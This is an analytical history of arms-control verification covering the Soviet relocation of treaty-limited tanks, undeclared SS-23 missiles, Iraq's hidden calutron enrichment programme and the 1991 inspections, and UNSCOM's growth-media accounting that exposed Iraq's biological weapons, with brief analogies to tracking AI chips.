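The other statement, which was only politically binding, covered the equipment already in the east. The Soviet Union promised to eliminate at least 14,500 items, including 6,000 tanks, or about a quarter of what had been moved east. It also promised not to use the rest as a strategic reserve or store it in sets ready for army units. According to *Reduction Years*, a later chapter of the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site, NATO could check the eastern reductions only by satellite. Russia inherited the promise and later set 2000 as a new deadline for keeping it, according to another part of the history.

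The military importance of this is debatable. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, written shortly before the signing, warned that the equipment could return to Europe as quickly as it had left. NATO's commander, General John Galvin, thought the Soviet army would need months to mobilise and train a force with it. The Soviet army was at least withdrawing from Eastern Europe, and its last troops were due to leave Germany by the end of 1994. Securing that departure had become the main Western aim.

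The Senate committee declined to blame anyone and said the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster. In principle, the negotiators could also have calculated each state's reductions from the 1988 figures, which they already had. But the Soviet Union would have had to agree, and using those figures would have given Gorbachev less reason to start withdrawing before the treaty was ready.

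Other governments also used the rules to limit what they had to destroy. Czechoslovakia listed some 5,560 items for export, which exempted them. The United States and other signatories questioned whether exports on this scale were normal. The United States planned to pass its surplus tanks to allies such as Turkey and Greece to avoid destroying any itself. The treaty expressly allowed such transfers, and the allies had to destroy older tanks in exchange, so NATO's total still fell.

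### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to oblige West Germany to scrap its American-made Pershing IA missiles as well. The United States insisted on a treaty between the two powers, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to destroy the German missiles unilaterally.

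The Soviet Union's allies also held missiles that the treaty did not cover. Soviet forces had brought SS-23s, mobile missiles at the lower end of the banned range, to East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the mid-1980s. In 1986 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, called such weapons on his territory "devil's stuff" and said he wanted them gone, according to Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*. At some point, however, the Soviet Union gave SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without announcing it.

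Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, wrote in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23 missiles when it signed the INF Treaty and 239 when the treaty took effect in June 1988. In October 1989, the month East German leader Erich Honecker fell from power, the Soviet Union reported that it had destroyed them all. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23s and was destroying them. An Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990) says that the United States then questioned Soviet officials, who confirmed transfers to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

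The first estimates were too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) reported 72 missiles in Czechoslovakia that might be SS-23s. Within days a Czechoslovak spokesman said there were "less than 10", according to JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a US government collection of translated reports. By September the estimate for all three countries was below 50, at most about a sixth of all SS-23s then known.

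Hyde said that American intelligence had "no inkling" of the missiles until the new governments told it about them. He was sceptical of verification and had an interest in making the failure look bad, but the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) also says that the United States did not learn of the transfers until 1990. A few dozen missiles are much easier to hide than 16,400 tanks. Inspectors in the Soviet Union could not have found the missiles either, because they were in other countries, which had not signed the treaty.

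### Why the date of the transfer mattered

The Soviet Union argued that the transfers were lawful because it had made them before signing the treaty and the recipients were not parties to it. The United States replied that the Soviets had acted in bad faith. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that a transfer after the agreement would have been a violation, but they could not prove when the transfers took place. Hyde doubted that old intelligence could settle the question, since nobody had been looking for these missiles at the time.

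If the Soviet account was true, the figure of 239 was correct and the treaty did not cover the missiles in East Germany. If the transfer came later, the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and probably filed a false declaration. An inspector who found the missiles could not have told which was true without the transfer papers. Even if the Soviet account was true, Soviet negotiators had pressed for the removal of the West German missiles while keeping quiet about comparable ones that their own allies held. Hyde pointed out that they must have considered which missiles to include when they corrected the total from 200 to 239.

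If a state leaves an item off a declaration that should include it, finding the item is evidence of a violation. The United States later made this charge about Russia's 9M729 missile. But a state can also arrange beforehand for items to fall outside the declaration, so that finding them reveals no breach. Satellites could have photographed every stored tank in Siberia without revealing one. Better detection would have helped with the 800 undeclared items, but it was up to the negotiators to deal with the 57,300 by deciding which area and owners the count would cover and when it would take place. The same would be true of AI chips that a state moved abroad before an agreement took effect.

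The tanks were also easier to deal with than the missiles. In 1991 the other governments could still refuse to ratify the CFE Treaty, and they used this to win concessions. The INF Treaty had been in force for almost two years when the SS-23s came to light, so the United States had to persuade the missiles' new owners instead. It secured the destruction of the connecting sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed their missiles, but in 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had fewer than ten, believed to be in working order, and cited cost, the environment and national security as reasons for keeping them. According to Richter, the allies finished eliminating their missiles in 2002. Each government decided for itself to do so, and the INF inspectors did not verify the destruction.

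## Iraq's calutrons and the inspections of 1991

Unlike the Soviet army, which moved its tanks openly before the count began, Iraq hid whole factories from inspectors who were already visiting twice a year. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, but in the 1980s it secretly built plants to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, using a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Outsiders confirmed this only in the summer of 1991, about nine years after the work began. By then Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with far wider rights than the IAEA normally has.

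### How a calutron works

Uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically but is about 1 per cent heavier. Electromagnetic isotope separation uses this difference in mass to separate the two isotopes in a machine called a calutron, short for "California University Cyclotron".

A calutron turns uranium into ions, which are atoms with an electric charge, and shoots them into a vacuum tank between the poles of a large magnet. The magnetic field bends each ion's path into a circle. If the ions have the same charge and energy, the radius of the circle is proportional to the square root of the ion's mass, so the heavier ions follow a slightly wider curve. After half a turn, the two isotopes land in different places. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, give the distance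 between them:

distance = radius × (difference in mass ÷ average mass)

With a radius of one metre, this is 100 × 3 ÷ 238, or about 1.3 centimetres. A separate pocket catches each isotope.

In practice, the ions leave their source at slightly different angles, so the beams blur and some uranium-238 lands in the wrong pocket. One pass through a high-output machine raises the share of uranium-235 to 20 per cent at most, and a second set of machines has to raise it above 90 per cent. The process is also slow, because all the uranium must travel through the machine in thin beams and workers have to keep stopping the machine to recover uranium that missed the pockets. Gsponer and Hurni estimated that a plant making 50 kilograms of uranium-235 a year would need at least 1,000 machines for the first stage and about 300 for the second.

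### Why nobody was looking for calutrons

The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to gaseous diffusion, which can process uranium in bulk. By the mid-1950s it had declassified most of the calutron's technical details. According to Gsponer and Hurni, officials believed that no country would choose this method to make weapons material.

Unpublished US studies from the late 1970s concluded that a country could secretly use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium, the kind that fuels power reactors, into bomb material. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) cites a paper by Paul Persiani of the Argonne National Laboratory about these studies. They do not seem to have changed what intelligence agencies looked for.

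Western governments watched mainly for centrifuges. A centrifuge plant needs special steel and precision machines that exporters may sell only with a licence, so a suspicious order can reveal it. Calutrons need vacuum pumps, electronics and large pieces of iron, which any physics laboratory might buy. It was reasonable to watch for centrifuges, because Iraq was also buying centrifuge parts in large quantities and getting help from German experts. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that when the IAEA set up its team for Iraq in April 1991, one of the first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme.

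*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by the former inspectors Davis and Kay, called the neglect of calutrons a major intelligence error and blamed independent experts and the IAEA as well as the intelligence agencies. Even after inspectors had started to find the evidence, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on calutrons.

Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, describes an Iraqi study from the second half of 1981 that ranked the method first. The method had clear advantages for Iraq. The science was in open literature, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the machines had no fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience. Iraq also had plenty of cheap electricity.

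The study came after an Israeli air raid destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981. Iraqi officials then debated whether to leave the NPT. Kay (1993) said in a talk that the diplomats wanted to stay, because leaving would attract attention, while the scientists wanted to leave. Saddam Hussein asked Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to lead the programme, whether staying in the treaty would hinder the secret work. By his own account, Jafar immediately said no, and the treaty did not hinder the work until the war.

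### Hiding the work

The research took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south of Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together covered little more than a quarter of the site, while Iraqi scientists built and tested calutrons in other parts of it. Tuwaitha was a genuine research centre, which made it excellent cover for physicists, workshops and radioactive material. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection of the other buildings, but it had never carried one out anywhere, and Davis and Kay found no record that any government had asked for one in Iraq.

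Iraq also cheated inside the inspected area. Its staff secretly irradiated uranium fuel in the Soviet-built reactor and separated about three grams of plutonium from it. This was far too little for a weapon, but the work gave them practice at producing plutonium.

In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to put up buildings for full-scale production at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. Iraq planned to install 90 calutrons there, the 70 larger ones with four beams each, and to make about 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iraqi builders then put up a copy of the plant, without foreign help, at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad. Albright thinks the leadership wanted a second plant that might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the first.

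Iraq limited what foreign suppliers could learn. It ordered the magnets' iron cores from Europe as rough castings, which looked unremarkable, and machined them into their final shape at its own factories. It called the weapons programme Petrochemical-3.

Tarmiya did not look like an important military site from above. It had no heavy fencing or air defences, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. Its power lines ran underground, and sources agree that the power supply was hard to see, but they disagree about how far the lines ran. Kay said 25 kilometres, Davis and Kay wrote of a substation several kilometres away, and Albright puts the distance at about half a kilometre.

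American intelligence received a weak report from a human source that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site. Photo interpreters checked it against their images and, according to Kay, rejected it because they saw no fences, air defences or power supply. Kay thought Iraq had learned what such analysts look for, partly from satellite intelligence that the United States had shared during the Iran-Iraq war. He also blamed "mirror imaging", assuming that another country will do things the way one's own did. The plant may also have escaped notice because it had barely started production, so it was using only a fraction of its planned power and giving off little heat.

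### A visit to CERN in 1979

André Gsponer, who co-wrote *Iraq's calutrons*, claims to have worked out in 1979 that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. He was then a young physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, on an experiment with an unusually large magnet. He drew this conclusion after an Iraqi engineer visited Klaus Freudenreich, the colleague in charge of the magnet, and asked detailed questions about how CERN had built it. The engineer said that Jafar, who had once worked with Freudenreich, had sent him, and that he was interested in storing energy. This made little sense, because energy storage would have required a superconducting magnet and CERN's was a conventional one.

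The visit very probably took place. Freudenreich confirmed it to a Swiss journalist in 1995, but said it had no particular significance and the engineer learned nothing beyond the published literature. Gsponer also seems to have drawn his conclusion well before the war. Erkman and colleagues quote his draft of a 1980 paper, which mentions Iraq's "strong interest in the technology of large magnets" in a paragraph on electromagnetic enrichment. He removed the chapter containing that paragraph before publication, partly because he feared for the safety of his former colleagues.

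When the story appeared in 1995, CERN's director-general replied that it established no direct link between the laboratory and the Iraqi bomb. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote that the magnet's basic design was of "no conceivable interest for calutrons". Isaac Chavet, an Israeli expert on isotope separation who was much friendlier to Gsponer, also thought the magnet would be very difficult to adapt. Iraq eventually chose a different design, but an engineer might well ask about a magnet while comparing options and later decide not to copy it.

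Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the Iraqi programme, lent Gsponer some support in 1999, when he recalled that Iraq had obtained magnet design software from CERN in the 1970s for its calutron work. Jafar, however, dates the formal comparison of methods, and the decision that followed, to the second half of 1981. Gsponer was probably right that Iraq was interested in calutrons in 1979, but he could hardly have discovered a plan to build the plants, because Iraq does not seem to have had one yet. His story would have given an intelligence agency good reason to ask more questions, but little basis for doing more than that.

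### From the first declaration to the convoy

During the war, a US pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, then only a secondary target. Photographs taken afterwards showed cranes and more than 100 people pulling out objects that looked to Kay like "giant frisbees". American commanders did not know what the objects were, but the reaction convinced them that the site mattered, and bombers destroyed both Tarmiya and its twin.

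In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and all related plants. The resolution assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA and created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere. Governments also gave them intelligence, which the IAEA previously had a policy of not using.

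In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. The IAEA knew this was false, because it had been checking Iraq's stock of highly enriched reactor fuel for years. In a second declaration, nine days later, Iraq admitted to some nuclear material and facilities that the agency had not known about. Iraq did not declare its enrichment programmes until July.

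The first inspection, from 14 to 22 May, found most of the declared fuel. Iraqi staff had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing and readily showed inspectors where it was. They were less helpful about the other buildings at Tuwaitha, which they had stripped of equipment. Some looked as if people had wrecked them further after the air raids, and there were signs of burned records. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a factory for making transformers, the inspectors noticed an enormous power supply and long rows of identical electrical cabinets, which a transformer factory would not have needed. They ruled out a centrifuge plant or missile factory but did not establish what the building was for.

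An Iraqi electrical engineer who fled the country while the first inspection team was still there said that he had worked on a huge calutron project. This gave analysts the idea they had lacked, and specialists who had run American calutrons in the 1940s could then make sense of the layout in the photographs from Tarmiya. But the engineer knew only part of the programme. Press reports said he claimed that Iraq had made 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which US officials doubted because he had no first-hand knowledge of the output.

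Environmental sampling provided weaker evidence. Iraq had held Western hostages near nuclear sites and released them in December 1990. According to one US official, particles collected from them were already evidence of calutrons, but analysts did not consider this conclusive until the defector spoke. Inspectors also sampled soil and other material around the suspected sites. Calutrons leave behind uranium with unusually little uranium-235, so such traces could help identify the method, but not the size of the plants.

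The inspectors learned where to look next from satellite or aircraft images. As soon as the first team left, Iraqis dug up large discs near Tuwaitha and began to move them on trucks. Analysts suspected that the discs were parts of calutron magnets. On 23 June, the second team, led by Kay, went to a military site at Abu Ghraib where the Iraqis had taken the equipment. Guards kept the inspectors out, but the inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery starting up inside. Iraq let them in three days later, after protests from the UN, but by then the site was empty.

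All the earlier visits had come with at least six hours' notice, but on 28 June the team arrived without warning at another military compound, at Fallujah. The guards again refused to let the team inspect it, but allowed some of the inspectors to climb a water tower, from which they saw nearly 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. In their rush, the Iraqis had left some of the equipment uncovered. Davis and Kay wrote that security men fired on the photographers, while other accounts describe warning shots over their heads. The inspectors kept their film. Iraq later presented a substitute convoy, and the inspectors spent two days documenting that it did not contain what they had photographed.

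The photographs proved that Iraq still had undeclared equipment and was hiding it, and they gave the Security Council definite evidence to act on. As the threat of stronger sanctions grew, Iraq declared on 7 July that it had worked on calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. Inspectors found most of the calutron equipment buried in the desert, where some of the magnets had survived Iraqi attempts to blow them up. They also visited the duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat and learned of nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. But Iraq maintained that it had complied with the NPT and had no weapons programme.

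### The documents in the car park

By August, inspectors could show that Iraq had enriched uranium, but not what the uranium was for. The fourth team, which worked from 27 July to 10 August, visited Al Atheer, a materials research site that Iraq later admitted it had built partly for weapons work. But on one visit, an inspector from an American weapons laboratory told Kay that it could not be a weapons site, because its workrooms would not have met US safety rules for radioactive material. The fifth team, in mid-September, mostly measured uranium and arranged to have the secretly made plutonium taken out of the country.

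Iraq had meanwhile been moving its records, and inspectors had found almost no documents at any of the plants. Intelligence sources pointed the sixth team, again under Kay, to two locations in central Baghdad. The team found reports on nuclear weapon design at the first on 23 September, and the staff and purchasing records of Petrochemical-3 at the second the next day. The second location was across the street from hotels where inspectors had stayed for months.

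The inspectors left the second building with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes. When they refused to give up the documents, Iraqi officials held them in the car park for four days. The team had no fax, so some members read pages aloud to headquarters over a satellite telephone. Television crews broadcast the standoff, which ended when both sides agreed to copy the documents together. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

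One of these documents was a progress report on work towards an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress the nuclear material. There were also payrolls and organisation charts, which gave inspectors names and linked the weapons work to Al Atheer. Iraq could no longer claim that the whole effort was civilian. On 14 October, during the seventh inspection, it acknowledged that it had studied nuclear weapons, and a week later it admitted the purpose of Al Atheer. The inspectors' report concluded that, if Iraq's account was accurate, the country did not yet have a practical weapon.

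### How close Iraq was

Davis and Kay published their estimates in July 1992. The table sets them beside others from the following years.

| | Davis and Kay | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to make enough uranium for a bomb | 18 to 30 months | Albright: not before 1992 or mid-1993, depending on the starting material, and probably at least a year or two later |
| Cost | $5–10 billion for the whole programme | Kay: $7–12 billion; Albright: more than $1 billion for enrichment alone |
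| People | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | Albright: probably only a few hundred key people |

The figure of 18 to 30 months appears in the summary above Davis and Kay's article. Counted from the bombing in January 1991, it gives a date between July 1992 and July 1993, close to Albright's best case. Davis and Kay were more cautious in the article. They wrote that Tarmiya could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year if it had worked as designed, but that they did not know whether Iraq could have got all 70 large machines running.

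Albright had good reasons to expect delays. Only eight machines were in place at Tarmiya when the war began. In November 1990, their best month, they produced about 5 per cent of their designed output. The whole calutron programme had made only about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost none of it highly enriched. Hamza told Albright that a few grams of more highly enriched uranium made in 1989 were partly a trick to quiet Jafar's critics.

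Inspectors initially overestimated the machines' performance. Iraqi officials said that those at Tuwaitha had achieved an "availability" of 35 per cent, which inspectors took to mean that they ran at full output 35 per cent of the time. The term actually meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. Albright worked this out from monthly progress reports, which were among the documents inspectors seized in September 1991 that proved the weapons programme existed. He calculated that the machines had averaged only about 15 per cent of full output in 1990.

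The experts who had dismissed calutrons were partly right about the technology, but they wrongly assumed that no government would spend so much on it. Albright thought Iraq could eventually have solved its problems if it had not invaded Kuwait and provoked a war.

The cost of the Tarmiya complex is harder to assess. Davis and Kay put it at $2–3 billion, while an Iraqi document that Albright cites gives about $165 million for the buildings and power supply. The larger figure presumably includes the machines, but the gap is still wide. The staff numbers depend on whether one counts builders and factory workers. The few hundred specialists matter most for judging whether Iraq could start again.

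Iraq also had a faster route to a bomb. Its secret plants would have taken years to deliver highly enriched uranium, but it already had some in the declared reactor fuel under IAEA inspection. In August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to extract that uranium and build a weapon within six months. By January 1991 the work was several months behind, and the bombing stopped it. Inspectors did not learn of the plan in 1991. It became known after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

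### Sites known before and after the war

Before the war, the IAEA inspected four facilities at one site, Tuwaitha. The map that Thorne published in early 1992 shows 19 sites connected with the nuclear programme, including Tuwaitha. Six were involved in mining, processing or storing uranium, 11 in enriching it and five in weapons work. The three counts add up to more than 19 because Tuwaitha is in all three groups and one other site is in two.

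The comparison exaggerates how little outsiders knew. Some of the 18 other sites were phosphate works or explosives factories, which were publicly known even though their nuclear role was secret. According to Davis and Kay, coalition aircraft had hit most of the plants that made the calutrons' parts and uranium feed. But the coalition could have bombed those plants without knowing everything they made, and Iraq had built two enrichment plants without any inspector visiting either.

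The map also leaves out Rashidiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, where according to Albright the centrifuge group had worked since 1987. Davis and Kay suspected in 1992 that Iraq was still hiding a centrifuge plant, because the materials it admitted importing were much more advanced than the centrifuges it had handed over. After Kamel's defection, Iraq gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. It had hidden all this from inspectors for four years after they photographed the convoy.

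## Iraq's biological weapons and the plant at Al Hakam, 1991–1998

Iraq declared its calutron plants for enriching uranium within two months of the first nuclear inspection, but it denied ever having made biological weapons until July 1995, even though inspectors had toured the main weapons factory, Al Hakam, in September 1991. Inspectors eventually forced the admission by comparing the amount of bacterial growth medium Iraq had imported with the amount its hospitals could have used.

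### UNSCOM and the first denials

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran the search and supervised the destruction of whatever Resolution 687 banned. The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and the plants that made them. UNSCOM had the same wide rights as the nuclear inspectors, and from August 1991 U-2 reconnaissance aircraft took photographs for it. The Security Council would not consider easing the ban on Iraqi oil exports until UNSCOM was satisfied. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, led the commission until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, took over.

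On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. By its later account, it then had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August, Iraqi officials admitted to a little military research at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, which they said had ended in 1990 before it produced anything. They kept to this story for four years, and in March 1995 Iraq declared that the whole effort had consisted of ten people who wrote ten research papers. UNSCOM's final report, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), describes a programme that began in 1973 and involved about 400 people.

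### A factory for animal feed

Al Hakam stood in the desert about 60 kilometres from Baghdad. According to the United Nations (2005), Iraq wanted a separate site for large-scale production because an accident at Salman Pak could have endangered the capital. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the new plant produced single-cell protein, an animal feed made of microbes grown in tanks called fermenters. This was a good cover because a weapons plant grows bacteria in the same kind of tank.

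Before the inspectors came, the staff cleaned the equipment and rehearsed answers to likely questions. They set up a fake laboratory and introduced Nasser Hindawi, an expert on single-cell protein, as the director. Hindawi later admitted that he had not been working on any single-cell protein project at the time. Officials also said that the plant worked on a biopesticide, a bacterium that kills insects. The plant did do this work, but several people later told the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that its purpose was to explain why the plant had the equipment.

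Al Hakam did not look like a feed factory. It was deep in the desert, with its buildings spread far apart behind fences and guards, and some of its staff came from the military research programme that Iraq had admitted to. Unlike Biopreparat, which supplied real medicines, Al Hakam never seriously tried to make its official product. It had hardly any protein to show, and most of that came from brewery waste.

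None of this was conclusive, since governments build plenty of badly placed and unproductive factories. Some inspectors even thought the evidence cleared the plant, and an internal report in 1994 concluded that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked the safety containment that such work was supposed to need. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, cites a former UNSCOM official's account that this conclusion infuriated some members of the team. The conclusion was mistaken because Iraq was willing to accept risks to its workers that the inspectors' own governments would not have accepted. An American inspector had made the same mistake at the nuclear site of Al Atheer.

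In 1989 Iraq's purchasing agency for the programme bought four filling machines and a dryer, supposedly for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak that Iraq had not previously mentioned. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the commission's reports, says that the dryer's specifications suited weapons better than pesticides. The agency had also tried to order anthrax strains known to be especially dangerous. Iraq denied this, but the would-be supplier confirmed it to UNSCOM.

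### The growth-media calculation

Laboratories grow bacteria on nutrient mixtures called growth media. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about the biological programme and tried to draw up a material balance for the media. Foreign suppliers could say how much they had sold, so UNSCOM did not have to rely on Iraqi records for one side of the balance.

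Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988. Officials said that the order was for the health ministry and that someone had bought far too much by mistake. But Iraq also declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the imports would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturers guaranteed them for only four or five years.

A mistake in the quantity would not have explained the packaging or the types of growth media ordered. Growth media spoil quickly once a container is open, so hospitals normally receive them in packs of a kilogram or less. This order came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It also consisted of only a few types, and did not include the ones that hospitals used most.

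Even so, the size of the order showed only that Iraq had bought too much. But much of the stock had gone, and if a clerk had just added too many zeros, the drums should still have been in a warehouse. *Unveiling the horrors* (Down To Earth, 1995) put the amount in question at 17 tonnes, which matches what UNSCOM found when it collected the remaining media for destruction the following year. The table gives the balance in rounded figures. Its allowance for hospitals is generous, because it assumes that hospitals used only this shipment for seven years.

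| | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imported in 1988 | 39,000 |
| Still in Iraq, destroyed in 1996 | 22,000 |
| Gone | 17,000 |
| Most that hospitals could have used, 1988–1994 | 1,400 |
| Unexplained | 15,600 |

The unexplained amount was probably larger, because some of the 22 tonnes seem to have come from other sources and Iraq had made further undeclared purchases. UNSCOM later put those purchases at more than 600 kilograms. The conclusion did not depend on exact figures, because about 10,000 kilograms would still be missing even if hospitals had used five times as much as Iraq said.

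Iraq tried to explain the gap with false documents. In 1991 it had transferred large amounts of media, with forged import documents, to Kimadia, the state company that supplied hospitals. In 1992 officials asked regional health departments to sign receipts for media they had never received. Some of the supposed recipients were hospitals in areas that had seen riots, where nobody could be expected to trace the drums. When UNSCOM questioned the documents that Iraq submitted in 1995, officials said they had "recreated" them from originals that no longer existed.

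The calculation proved that somebody had consumed or removed a great deal of bacterial food, but it did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. A vaccine factory might have used it, but Iraq would then have had to name the factory, and inspectors could have checked its tanks and output. In its April 1995 report, UNSCOM told the Security Council that, without a legitimate explanation, there was a high risk that Iraq had used the material to make biological agents.

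Customs and sales records would also be a natural place to start counting AI chips, because they come from sellers who may have no reason to protect the buyer. Chips would be easier to track in one respect, since their owner could not claim to have used them up.

### The admission of July 1995

UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis about the programme and presented its conclusions to the Iraqi government in February 1995. Iraq denied everything, and the declaration it submitted in March conflicted with the evidence so much that UNSCOM saw no point in checking it. UNSCOM kept gathering information from companies that had sold Iraq equipment and growth media. According to the United Nations (2003), UNSCOM asked Iraq in May and June to explain the evidence.

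By then Iraqi leaders hoped for an end to sanctions. In late May Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Ekeus that Iraq would discuss its biological work in late June if UNSCOM first declared the chemical and missile cases closed. Ekeus would not declare them closed, but he reported in June that UNSCOM had achieved most of what the resolution required in those two areas. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted producing large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam but still denied putting any into weapons.

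Iraq's admission came more than five weeks before Hussein Kamel left the country, so his defection cannot have caused it. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a later Senate report, quotes a US intelligence estimate that says Iraq admitted the programme only after UNSCOM presented "irrefutable evidence" about the growth media. That evidence probably explains why Iraq had to say something, but the prospect of sanctions relief seems to have determined when. Without that prospect, Iraq might have continued to deny the programme.

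The calculation also shaped what Iraq admitted. Iraq had no credible civilian explanation for the missing growth media, so it said the media had been used to make biological agents. UNSCOM suspected that officials had worked out the production figures to account for the missing amount. Iraq later acknowledged that it had calculated its media use from the amount of agent it claimed to have made, plus an allowance for failed batches, so neither figure was evidence for the other.

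### What Hussein Kamel's defection added

Iraq submitted its new biological declaration on 4 August. The next day Aziz warned that Iraq would stop cooperating with the UN unless the Council made progress towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. On 7 August Kamel, the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Within a week Aziz withdrew the deadline, and a colleague invited Ekeus to Baghdad.

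Ekeus arrived on 17 August. Aziz told him that Kamel had hidden information from the inspectors without the other leaders' knowledge, and that Iraq would now cooperate fully. The same evening, officials admitted for the first time that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the 1991 war. They later revised the number of bombs to 157. They also named further agents and sites that evening. The declaration Iraq had submitted less than two weeks earlier was now void.

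None of this information came from Kamel. Ekeus met him only on the way home, after the Iraqi government had made its new disclosures. The government apparently expected Kamel to talk and wanted to give its own version first. Kamel did provide useful information, but much of what he said did not point to a secret arsenal. In UNSCOM's record of the interview, he said that nuclear work had stopped, although blueprints survived on microfiche. He also did not dispute Iraq's claim to have eliminated its chemical and biological weapons.

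On 20 August, Iraqi officials diverted Ekeus on his way to the airport to a chicken farm they said belonged to Kamel. He found 147 boxes of documents there, according to Cockburn's report in the Independent. The IAEA also mentions tonnes of metal. The documents covered all the weapons programmes and included an April 1991 order for the staff of Al Atheer to remove evidence, alter the site and practise for inspections.

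Kamel is unlikely to have hidden all this alone. The manager told UNSCOM that officers of the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam Hussein and his government, had taken over the farm about ten days before Ekeus's visit. Aerial pictures showed that somebody had removed several shipping containers shortly before the handover. The boxes contained nothing from the defence ministry and nothing about the production methods Iraq had mastered, so UNSCOM concluded that officials had sorted the papers first.

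The defection made the biggest difference to the missile and chemical cases, which UNSCOM had thought it understood. In its April 1995 report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), the commission said it had "essentially completed" its accounting of the missile programme. In its October report, also published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it revised that judgment. Iraq had made and concealed missile engines, and its programme for VX, a nerve agent, was much larger than it had declared.

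Iraq had also falsified the missile balance. In 1992 it said it had secretly destroyed 89 imported missiles the year before, but it had destroyed only 83. The extra six helped hide the engines it had made itself. Iraq had chosen the numbers so that the balance would seem to add up, and UNSCOM had accepted it.

### How Iraq hid weapons and records

UNSCOM concluded from the documents that the government had organised the concealment. In spring 1991 the president's office collected lists of the weapons that had survived the war. A committee that included Aziz then decided which of them to declare. According to UNSCOM's reconstruction, Iraq offered some of its weapons, mainly older ones, and planned to keep the means to make more. It also planned to deny having any biological weapons.

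The plan changed after inspectors photographed the convoy of calutron parts at Fallujah in June. Iraqi leaders decided to declare the uranium plants and secretly destroy many of the other weapons they had kept. The secret destruction violated the resolution, which required international supervision, and Iraq did not admit it until March 1992. It also made hiding things easier, because UNSCOM would not look for a missile part it believed had been destroyed.

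In 1992 Iraqi officials showed inspectors what they said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nose cones and found this broadly convincing. Officials later admitted that they had planted about 25 of the nose cones. Only 20 of the 45 warheads had been chemical, and the other 25 were biological warheads, which Iraq was still denying in 1992.

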